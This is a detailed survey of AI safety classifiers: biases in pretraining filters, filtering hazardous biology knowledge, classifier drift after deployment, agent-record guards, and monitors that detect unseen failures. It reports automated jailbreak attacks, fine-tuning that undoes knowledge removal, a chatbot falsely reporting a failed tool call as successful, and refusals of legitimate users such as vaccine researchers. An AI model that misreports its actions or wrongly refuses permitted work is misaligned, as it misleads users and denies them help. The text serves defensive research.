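| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

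Stranisci and colleagues conclude that these systems disproportionately erase marginalised groups. The figures don't establish this, because they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Suppose the filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group and 100 of 1,000 about another, and the word list accounts for 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100. The audit's method would give the list a rate of 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, even though it flags a larger share of all sentences about the second group (5%, against 0.8% for the first).

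The most extreme result shows how much the selection matters. The word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, so nearly all of them contained a sexual term, while the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. A batch of pornographic pages would explain this better than mentions of the region triggering the filter. The table does suggest that when filters flag text about women or transgender people, sexual vocabulary is more often the reason, which is consistent with the complaint about word lists.

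Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guards flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence about examining warts that the Dolma classifier had marked as toxic. But the team had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guards gave different results, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary web text. The students were also deciding whether a document should stay in a training corpus, which is not the question guard models are trained to answer.

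The evidence that the filters and Llama Guard apply different policies is stronger. On sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. A developer who uses a toxicity filter on the corpus and a guard on the output therefore enforces two different policies and can't assume that one will catch what the other misses.

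### The case for keeping toxic text

Removing toxic text may also make a model harder to detoxify. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that a toxicity filter made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues deliberately added toxic text to the pretraining data.

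Li and colleagues start from the idea that a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and changing one concept also changes others. They measure a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap (the absolute cosine of the angle between the directions). In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into 4 dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. If the same holds for toxicity, a model trained on more toxic text should have a toxicity direction that overlaps less with others, so a developer can suppress it with less damage to other concepts.

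Li and colleagues then trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25%. Classifiers built on the models' activations recognised toxicity better when the model had been trained on 4chan text, by about one percentage point on average.

To detoxify the models, the team shifted the activations away from the toxic direction at three strengths. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies with one marked as better. Perspective scored the models' outputs on a scale of 0 to 100 for prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and Toxigen, a set of texts about 13 demographic groups. The rows below pair treatments that left the models with similar losses.

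| Training data | Treatment | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
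| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic and the steered and DPO-trained models less toxic. With steering, the benefit of the 4chan text at similar loss is large on Toxigen but small or absent on *RealToxicityPrompts*. With DPO, it is large on both. Perspective's false alarms tend to involve mentions of identity, and Toxigen contains many such mentions, so part of the gain there may come from the steered model mentioning identity groups less, and nobody checked the outputs by hand.

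The team also tested an automated attack that searches for prompts that produce harmful replies. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean model. That difference could be due to chance. It could also be because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A damaged model may be worse at giving harmful help.

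These models are small and were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens. The best share of 4chan text was 10%, or a little over 2 billion tokens. Perspective scores about 0.6% of C4's documents as toxic. If a similar share of a trillion-token corpus were toxic, it would already contain about 6 billion toxic tokens. That may or may not be enough, because the experiment doesn't show whether a model needs a certain amount of toxic text or a certain proportion. The experiment is therefore better evidence for leaving some toxic text in than for adding more.

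A developer can also use toxic text without training the main model on it. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (Park and Rudzicz, 2022) fine-tuned a copy of a small GPT-2 model on the most toxic web pages. As the original model writes, the program lowers the probability of any word that is more likely under the copy. If the original gives a word a probability of 2% and the copy gives it 5%, the program multiplies the 2% by e^(−100 × 0.03), or about 0.05. The method lowered the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5%, and from 11.2% to 5.8% for a model already fine-tuned on non-toxic pages. The paper used Perspective both to select the toxic pages and to score the results, so some of this gain could be overfitting. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) instead rewrites unsafe web text as safer narratives and adds examples of refusals to the training data.

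### Filters on dangerous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A user can remove such a model's refusals or skip an output classifier, but can't easily add knowledge the model never learned.

The filter had two stages. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. This check took little computation and decided about 92% of cases. A small fine-tuned classifier assessed the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the language model.

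The team preferred deleting too much to missing something. For their strictest model, they skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the documents for the final stage of training. The classifier would have cleared nearly half of the deleted final-stage documents.

"Deep Ignorance" trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology with both harmful and legitimate uses. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the paper also used a version that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear loss. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of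 relevant papers. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous topics, worked about as well at first, but fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a model with a search tool could recover much of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many for a determined attacker, who may find good training data harder to get than computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering was relatively easy to reverse in the models it studied, which process protein sequences instead of text.

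Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's advantage over guessing, which scores 25%, fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on other subjects did not drop significantly.

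The same experiment is a clear case of distribution shift. The team had no labelled documents, so they tested their classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, had the highest F1, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. Running Claude on the whole corpus was too expensive, so they tried it as a second step after the small classifier. This made the filter worse, and the model trained on the filtered data answered weapons questions slightly more accurately than the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones. Although the harmful test documents were answers to questions from WMDP, the benchmark they later used to measure the filter's effect, the classifiers' ranking on the test documents didn't match their results as filters.

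### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens because a model can learn from short fragments, and deleting every document that contains one would waste a great deal of useful text. GPT-2, for example, was trained on English documents but picked up some French from phrases quoted in them.

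Because labelling individual tokens by hand would be slow, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features of a language model's activations that correspond to medical topics. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. A small classifier trained on these labels did the filtering. It had an F1 of 0.89 on web text.

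The largest models tested had 1.8 billion parameters. After the stricter form of token filtering, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

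*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to recover an unfiltered model's performance as a model trained with filtering alone. The approach still depends on a classifier or some other way to decide which text is medical.

### How much error each filter can bear

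O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not against tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise judges filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The hypothesis fits the results of Welbl and colleagues, who built a toxicity classifier on their model's activations and found that the strictest filter lowered the classifier's F1 only from 0.78 to 0.73. People make insults out of ordinary words, so a model can learn to produce and recognise insults from text that no filter would remove.

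A model has to recognise insults to avoid writing them or to help a user who has received one. But it can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent without knowing how, as long as it recognises the subject.

Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with the stricter token filter refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. They attribute this to the model only having to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So a model can be ignorant of a subject and still refuse the right questions, but not every filter achieves both.

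A toxicity filter's misses do little harm, because later training can suppress much of the toxicity that remains, and some exposure to it may even help. False alarms do more harm because they repeatedly affect the same groups and dialects, and later training doesn't easily replace the missing text. A developer should choose a high threshold that removes only blatant abuse, and check what the filter deletes for each group.

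A filter on dangerous knowledge needs high recall instead, because the same fact may appear in many documents. If a fact appears in 20 documents and the filter catches 80% of them on average, it has about a 1% chance of catching all 20, assuming its errors are independent. At 99% recall, the chance is 82%. A model may need to see a fact several times to learn it, so a surviving copy isn't always a failure. But errors are often not independent, and a classifier that misses one subject area may leave all 20 documents in the training data.

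High recall usually means many false alarms. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 10,000 of them dangerous, a filter with a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 5% would miss 100 dangerous documents and delete about 5 million harmless ones. That may be acceptable if the harmless documents it deletes are mostly specialised biology and the model keeps its general abilities. A developer can give trusted users some of the deleted knowledge, either through a database the model can search, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, or by training a separate version on the deleted text.

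Rathi and Radford also measured the effect of classifier errors by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with the original token labels 11% of the time, and flipping 5% of its decisions raises that to about 15%. Even small increases in this range made the filter much less effective.

Rathi and Radford argue that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer lowers the threshold and trains a large enough model. The filter then removes nearly all of the unwanted text along with some useful text, and a large model can learn the useful skills from what remains. But they tested lower thresholds only with their best classifier, and on models with at most 521 million parameters. More aggressive filtering also made the models worse at everything else. The method does tolerate some imprecision in its labels. In a separate test,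 classifiers trained on coarser labels that marked whole sentences or documents as medical were only slightly less effective as filters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that slip through.

A hazard filter's recall is also difficult to check. If one document in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones, about one in a million of the remaining documents is dangerous, so reviewers would have to read about a million documents to find a single miss. In practice, a developer has to train a model on the filtered corpus and test whether it can provide the hazardous information.

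## Changes in users and traffic after deployment

A pretraining filter runs before anyone uses the model, but classifiers on a chatbot's input and output run for as long as the chatbot does, on traffic that may come to differ from the messages the deployer tested them on. At least five things can change, and they affect the classifiers' errors differently.

| What changes | Invented example | Effect on errors |
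|---|---|---|
| Who the users are | Chemists start using a general chatbot | The overall error rates move towards those of the new group |
| What users ask | The chatbot gains access to email, and users ask it to send messages | Recall and the false positive rate can change for every group |
| How common harm is | After a data breach, more users try to write phishing emails | Precision changes, even if recall and the false positive rate don't |
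| What the policy counts as harm | The deployer bans personal medical advice | Some correct verdicts become errors overnight |
| Which model the classifier reads from | The deployer updates the chatbot whose activations a classifier uses | Every error rate can change at once |

The first change can look like a fault in the classifier. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary users' harmless messages and 10% of chemists', because chemists often ask about toxic compounds. While chemists send 1% of the harmless messages, the overall false positive rate is

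0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

If their share grows to 10%, the rate becomes

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 10% = 1.45%

The guard has not changed, and it still flags one in ten of each chemist's harmless messages. But the overall false-alarm rate has more than doubled, and chemists now account for 69% of the false alarms, up from 17%. A deployer who sees only the overall rate might raise the threshold for everyone and miss more harmful messages from other users. Separate rates for each group would show that chemists had the same high false-alarm rate from the start.

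### How much real users differ

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of the users' turns. *WildChat*, which collected chats with OpenAI's models, had earlier reported 6.05% for its own data and 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the Vicuna demo and a website for comparing chatbots.

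Much of the gap between 2.9% and 6.05% may come from how the teams collected the conversations. People choose which chats to publish and probably leave out the embarrassing ones, whereas WildChat's users agreed to have their chats recorded in exchange for free access. OpenAI may also have changed its moderation service between the two measurements.

The rates in the new collection also vary by platform, and the ranking of platforms depends on the classifier. The table gives the percentage of user turns flagged by OpenAI's service and by Detoxify, at a low threshold of 0.1.

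| Platform | OpenAI | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| ChatGPT | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Gemini | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Grok | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Claude's users have the second-lowest flagging rate by one measure and the highest by the other, although only 946 of the conversations are with Claude. Nobody checked how many of the flagged turns were harmful.

If these differences reflected real harm, they would matter to a deployer because a guard's precision depends on the base rate. A guard with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 77% at Grok's rate of 4.0%, but only 51% at Perplexity's 1.3%.

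People also use the products for different things. Yan and colleagues used a language model to sort requests by topic. It classed 63% of Perplexity requests as seeking information, compared with 34% of ChatGPT requests. On every platform, replies tended to score higher for toxicity in conversations where the user's turns also scored higher. A change in users is therefore likely to affect the output classifier as well as the input classifier.

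Prompts to a single service can differ nearly as much. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared English opening prompts in WildChat using MAUVE, a measure of how much two collections of text overlap. A score near 1 means the collections are almost indistinguishable, and random samples from the whole dataset averaged 0.96. Scores averaged 0.54 between earlier and later periods, 0.61 between groups of users defined by when they joined and how often they wrote, and 0.05 between places such as California and Tokyo. Seegmiller and Preum also read a small sample of prompts, in which later prompts tended to be longer and more specific about format, and heavy users often reused a template.

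They then measured how such differences affect language models rather than safety classifiers. They fine-tuned one model on prompts from before the change and a second on prompts that included the new period, user group or place, and had GPT-4o compare their answers to new prompts. For changes over time, the first model lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. For a different user group or place, it lost almost 90%. Reused templates may explain part of that higher loss rate, since a model trained on a template can learn exactly what answer the template requires. A safety classifier only has to decide whether a message is harmful, so it might lose much less accuracy, or lose it on different messages.

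### From chat messages to agent records

When a deployer gives a chatbot software tools, a guard may have to judge a long record of instructions, tool calls and results instead of a single message. Pham and colleagues tested guards on ATBench, a benchmark of such records. The table gives F1 and expected calibration error as percentages.

| Guard | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3 | 38.9 |
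| Qwen3Guard 4B | 8.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 49.2 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 60.5 | 22.0 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 | 7.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B, trained on agent records | 71.1 | 33.6 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 74.7 on ToxicChat, with a calibration error of only 6.3. On agent records, it was usually wrong about the unsafe cases, and its confidence scores gave little indication of which verdicts were wrong. A deployer who sends low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would therefore lose much of the protection of that review just when the classifier was making more mistakes.

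The team made UniGuard by training the small Qwen3Guard further. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a longer conversation, as a record of one agent, and as a record of several agents. During training, they rewarded the guard for representing versions of the same case alike when they had the same label. Without this part of the training objective, F1 on ATBench fell to 42.6. The extra training changed F1 on eight chat tests by about one point at most, so the guard did not become noticeably worse at classifying chats.

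The gain is hard to judge from the table alone. If half the records in a benchmark are unsafe, flagging every record gives an F1 of 67, so a score of 66.4 is weak evidence by itself. UniGuard had also trained on synthetic agent records, so ATBench tested it more on an unfamiliar record format than on agents as a new kind of input. The more useful result for a deployer is that the ordinary chat guards did far worse on agent records. The deployer decides when to add tools, and so can test the guard on such records first.

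### Failure without warning

A language model represents a text as a list of numbers called an embedding. A deployer can use the embeddings from the chatbot's own model to train a small classifier that needs little compute. But if the deployer later updates the model, the embeddings change, and the classifier still has the weights it learned from the old ones.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change. They trained a logistic regression classifier on embeddings of 7,000 comments from Civil Comments, added disturbances to the stored embeddings of 2,000 others, and tested the classifier on the altered embeddings. The AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so a deployer who monitored it would have seen little sign of how badly the classifier was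 failing. Of the wrong verdicts, 72% had a confidence above 80%.

Logistic regression converts a weighted total of its input features to a probability, and totals far from zero give high confidence. A random disturbance can move a total from well below zero to well above it, which makes the verdict wrong but leaves the confidence as high as before.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance that ruins the classifier as 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of about one degree. This greatly understates their main kind of disturbance, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, while the embedding has a length of 1, so the noise turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

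One degree is the correct figure for another version of the experiment, which moved all the embeddings by the same small amount in the same direction. That should barely affect the AUC, because it shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leaves their order intact. Yet the paper reports a collapse in this version too, which its formulas don't explain.

The researchers didn't test any real model updates, and they list the size of the change such updates cause as unknown. The experiment is good evidence that average confidence is a poor way to detect a failing classifier, but it can't show how often an update would break one. The researchers also report that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate from harmless text. But they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with an instruction-tuned one of 4 billion, so the difference in size could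 explain the result.

This is probably the easiest of the five changes to handle, because the deployer usually knows when the model will be updated and the labels on old texts remain valid. Before switching models, the deployer can run those texts through the new model, test the classifier on the new embeddings and retrain it if necessary. A deployer who uses a classifier run by another company may not get that chance, as researchers discovered when Jigsaw retrained Perspective without notice.

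Guards that read text can also fail without a visible error. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies models that reason before giving a safety score. If the deployer limits the length of a model's output, the reasoning may use up the limit before the model gives a score, and the software then records a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts.

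To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed a limit of about 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and about 117 on harmful prompts with attack text attached. A limit chosen on simple harmless prompts can therefore be too low for other messages, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of harmfulness. Software should treat a missing score as a failure so that somebody notices it.

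### Alarms without new labels

Labelling messages takes time, so many monitoring methods look for changes in unlabelled traffic. Researchers tested the methods described here only on fixed benchmarks or on stored text with artificial changes, so there is little evidence of how well they work for live safety classifiers.

One simple way to detect a change in traffic is to compare a guard's recent scores with its scores from testing, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. This is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the scores were below 0.2 in testing but only 70% of the latest 100 are, the statistic is at least 0.20. A monitor raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold the deployer set using unchanged traffic.

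Leong tested the monitor with four classifiers and five kinds of change. In 86.8% of trials, it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 messages after the change.

These changes were abrupt and large. The reference messages were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the change was much easier to detect than a gradual rise in the number of chemists would be. An alarm also doesn't mean that the classifier has become less accurate. If more users ask for harmful things and the guard correctly gives them high scores, the distribution of scores changes just as it would if the guard had begun to score harmless messages too high. On varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative messages.

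Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a more gradual change. They ran Llama Guard 3 on pairs of prompts and replies, and steadily raised the share belonging to a new category of harm from 0 to 30% over 19,000 pairs. Their monitor adds two small classifiers that use the guard's activations to estimate the chance that its verdict is wrong. One checks "safe" verdicts for missed harm, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content flagged by mistake. The monitor raises an alarm when likely errors of either kind become more common.

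The new monitor detected the change in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of the traffic. By then about 7,300 pairs had arrived since the increase began, roughly 420 of them from the new category. A KS monitor on the guard's scores also detected all 100 changes, typically at 13.4%. It raised no false alarms on 90 streams of unchanged traffic, whereas the new monitor raised 14. If the aim is only to detect a change, the simpler KS monitor looks at least as good, and it doesn't need access to the guard's activations.

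Monitoring the scores can't help when a guard confidently passes a new kind of harm. Suppose users begin to ask for help with a fraud in terms absent from the guard's training data, and it scores their requests near zero, as it does ordinary chat. The distribution of scores then barely changes. A deployer might still notice that the texts themselves are unusual, and some methods test for this directly.

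Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much such methods add. Since they couldn't be sure what data existing guards had been trained on, they trained their own on deliberately narrow data and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of that data. In one example, a chatbot's tool call fails, but the chatbot tells the user it succeeded. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the guard labels this conversation safe too.

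The team combined the guard with two measures of how unfamiliar a text is. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the text's activations lie from those of the training examples, relative to how much those examples vary. Adding these measures raised average recall on the new failures from 39% to 45%. This was a bigger gain than the team got from a guard with 20 times as many parameters, but the combined system still missed more than half of the failures.

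Flagging unfamiliar texts could also cause many more false alarms for new but harmless users, such as the chemists, because their conversations would be unfamiliar too. The recall figures don't measure this, and Feng and colleagues set the false positive rate using safe conversations of a familiar kind. They suggest adding harmless unfamiliar conversations to the training data, but someone first has to establish that those conversations are harmless.

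### Adapting after an alarm

One response to an alarm is to let the classifier abstain when it is unsure. Leong used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels chosen to contain the right one at a stated rate, say 90% of the time. If the set contains exactly one label, the software uses it. Otherwise it abstains and can pass the message to a person.

The 90% holds only while new messages resemble the labelled ones used for calibration. After an alarm, Leong's method tries to restore it by giving more weight to the labelled messages most like the new traffic. It finds these by training a second classifier to tell old messages from new ones.

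For three of the four safety classifiers, this second classifier separated old messages from new ones perfectly. No old message resembled the new traffic, so the method gave every old message the same minimum weight, and the reweighting had no effect. The software reported no error. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made the separation less complete, and the share of sets containing the right label rose by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this only for changes over time and never tested the alarm and the abstention step together.

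Sandoval and Topcu instead use new labels to update the two small classifiers and leave the guard unchanged. Besides raising alarms, these classifiers can reverse a guard verdict that is probably wrong. After an alarm, the software collects labels for 300 recent pairs and uses them to retrain the classifiers. It accepts the update if, compared with their levels before the change, recall is no more than 5 percentage points lower and the false positive rate is no more than 5 points higher. Otherwise it collects more labels, up to a limit.

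When GPT-5 Nano's labels were used in place of the deployer's policy, 79 of 100 repairs met this standard, typically after 600 labels. But only 44 of the 79 accepted updates improved recall over the previous version, and the typical gain was 1.4 points. In many of the other cases, the old version may already have been within the 5-point allowance.

Repeated repairs may also make later changes harder to detect. After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu added the new category to the traffic that the monitor treats as normal. In two of five series of changes, a later category of harm set off no alarm. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so the deployer would not have learned whether the guard was missing that category.

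The two classifiers are more convincing as a response to a change of policy. Sandoval and Topcu added a rule that counts a promise to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the three guards they tested had not been trained on such a rule. On one dataset, the share of violations these guards caught was about 12 percentage points lower for the new rule than for the rules they had trained on. The correction reduced the gap to less than 2 points. Over the whole policy, it caught 70% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 had passed, but it also raised the guard's false positive rate on that dataset from 4.9% to 8.0%.

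In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) updated a toxicity classifier using 800 recent comments. They mainly chose comments that the old version was likely to get wrong, such as toxic ones with low scores, and added some on which it was uncertain. They tested the updated classifier on Civil Comments from 2017, after training on earlier years, and on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The false positive rates below were calculated from the paper's other figures.

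| Test data | Update | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 22% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | 800 chosen comments | 87.8% | 21% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 63% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | 800 chosen comments | 85.2% | 71% | 60.1% |

On Civil Comments, the updated classifier found more toxic comments without raising more false alarms. Its recall rose more on DynaHate, but partly because it became more likely to flag any text, toxic or harmless. It flagged about 71% of the harmless texts in DynaHate, and its accuracy there was only 5 percentage points higher than flagging every text would achieve.

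Xin and colleagues report lower recall when they chose the 800 comments at random, half of them toxic and half harmless. That comparison may be unsound, because the figures for the random updates imply a smaller share of toxic comments in the test data, a third instead of a half on Civil Comments and 43% instead of 55% on DynaHate.

### What people have to label

The same study monitors several signals separately, since a change that affects one group can disappear in an average. On the 2017 comments, the general mix of language had shifted by 0.08, below the team's alarm threshold of 0.30, and the classifier's average uncertainty and toxicity score had hardly changed. But two other signals raised an alarm. The share of comments attacking an identity group had grown by about 3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had grown by about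 1 percentage point.

Xin and colleagues present this as a reason to monitor subgroups. It is at least as good a reason to pay for labels, because both signals depended on human annotations and none of the signals that a deployer could compute without them raised an alarm. The team also chose the thresholds, and a lower one would have set off the general alarm. On DynaHate, where the change was much larger, the classifier's uncertainty and scores did raise alarms without labels.

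A deployer can get labels by having people regularly review a sample of live messages, though how much the sample reveals depends on the kind of error. Suppose 0.5% of the messages in the chemist example are harmful and the guard catches 80% of them. As the chemists' share of the harmless messages grows from 1% to 10%, the guard's precision falls from about 40% to 22%. If reviewers check 200 flagged messages before and after this change, they will find about 80 harmful ones the first time and 43 the second, a difference too large to be chance. Sorting the false alarms by topic would then show that the increase came from the chemists' messages.

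Missed harm takes far more reviewing to find. In this example, about one in 1,000 of the messages that the guard passes is harmful. If its recall fell from 80% to 60%, about two in 1,000 would be. Reviewers who read 1,000 passed messages before and after the drop would have almost no chance of noticing it, and they would need to read about 30,000 each time to detect it reliably. Human review of flagged content, such as OpenAI's, can reveal false alarms but not the harm that the classifier missed.

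Reviewers can find more of the missed harm by reading the highest-scoring messages that the guard passed, although a similar method found fewer than half of the hateful tweets in most *HateDay* samples. Reading only those messages also leaves out the ones that the guard passes with confidence, where a new kind of harm is most likely to go unnoticed. A deployer therefore needs to review some messages at random as well, despite the cost. User reports can supplement this review when the harm has a visible victim, but someone who gets help with a dangerous task has no reason to report it.

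## Why hazardous technical help differs from toxic language

The safety classifiers that guard against the most serious harms are built to detect hazardous technical help rather than offensive text. Hazardous technical help is help with a dangerous task, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer system, whatever the tone. Detecting it differs from detecting toxicity in several ways, some of which make the record of toxicity classifiers more relevant and some less.

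Four invented messages to a chatbot show how far apart the two tasks can be.

| Message | Toxic? | Mentions chemical weapons? | Asks for hazardous help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot like you would call table salt an acid." | Yes | No | No |
| "Could you explain why governments banned chemical weapons?" | No | Yes | No |
| "Would you kindly write me instructions for making a chemical weapon?" | No | Yes | Yes |
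| "Stop whining, you useless machine, and tell me how to make a chemical weapon." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A perfect toxicity classifier would flag the first and last messages, so as a detector of hazardous requests it would be right about two of the four, no better than chance. A classifier that flagged every mention of chemical weapons would catch both requests for instructions, but it would also flag the history question.

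### Usable content instead of wording

An insult's harm lies mostly in its wording, so a polite rewrite removes much of it. Instructions for making a weapon are just as useful in polite English, rude English or Portuguese. Toxicity classifiers transferred best between datasets full of blunt abuse, which has telltale words. Hazardous help has no such words, so those results give little reason for confidence in classifiers meant to detect it.

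The shortcuts that toxicity classifiers learn are more relevant here. Dangerous subjects have their own vocabulary, but most people who use it are students, chemists, doctors or security staff. A safety classifier can lower its training error by flagging that vocabulary, just as toxicity classifiers learned to flag the word "gay". The false alarms then affect people in certain occupations instead of certain social groups.

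A larger difficulty is dual use, the property of information that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI set out a list of biological content in its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software. The list has three main levels:

- **Weaponization**: help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual use**: practical help with creating or modifying biological agents that can reproduce, which vaccine researchers may also need.
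- **Low-risk dual use**: general scientific explanations that wouldn't enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests at the first level and never to give detailed, practical help with dual-use topics. The model can therefore refuse a vaccine researcher even when every part of the system works as intended. Toxic language has a few similar cases, such as a journalist quoting a slur, but they are a small part of the problem. The record of toxicity classifiers is a poor guide to dual use, because a better classifier would have removed most of their errors.

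### Specialists as labellers

Toxicity is defined by how readers react, so ordinary readers are the right people to label it. But most of them can't tell whether a technical reply would help someone build a weapon or only repeats a school textbook. OpenAI had biology experts label every example used to test its main biology monitor and compare their standards.

Even specialists can be unsure about procedures they haven't used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which scientists wrote up their own laboratory procedures, introduced a mistake and asked what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts with doctorates attempted the questions, and the expert at the 80th percentile answered only 36.4% correctly, compared with 48.4% for Astra. The questions covered ordinary laboratory work and didn't involve labelling hazards, but the scores suggest that experts can also misjudge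 whether detailed instructions would work.

More careful reading would not have settled every disagreement among the raters of Wikipedia comments, because people differ over what counts as an attack. Whether a hazardous technical procedure works is a question of fact, so better-informed labellers should agree more. The long dispute over definitions of toxicity is therefore less relevant to classifiers for hazardous technical help.

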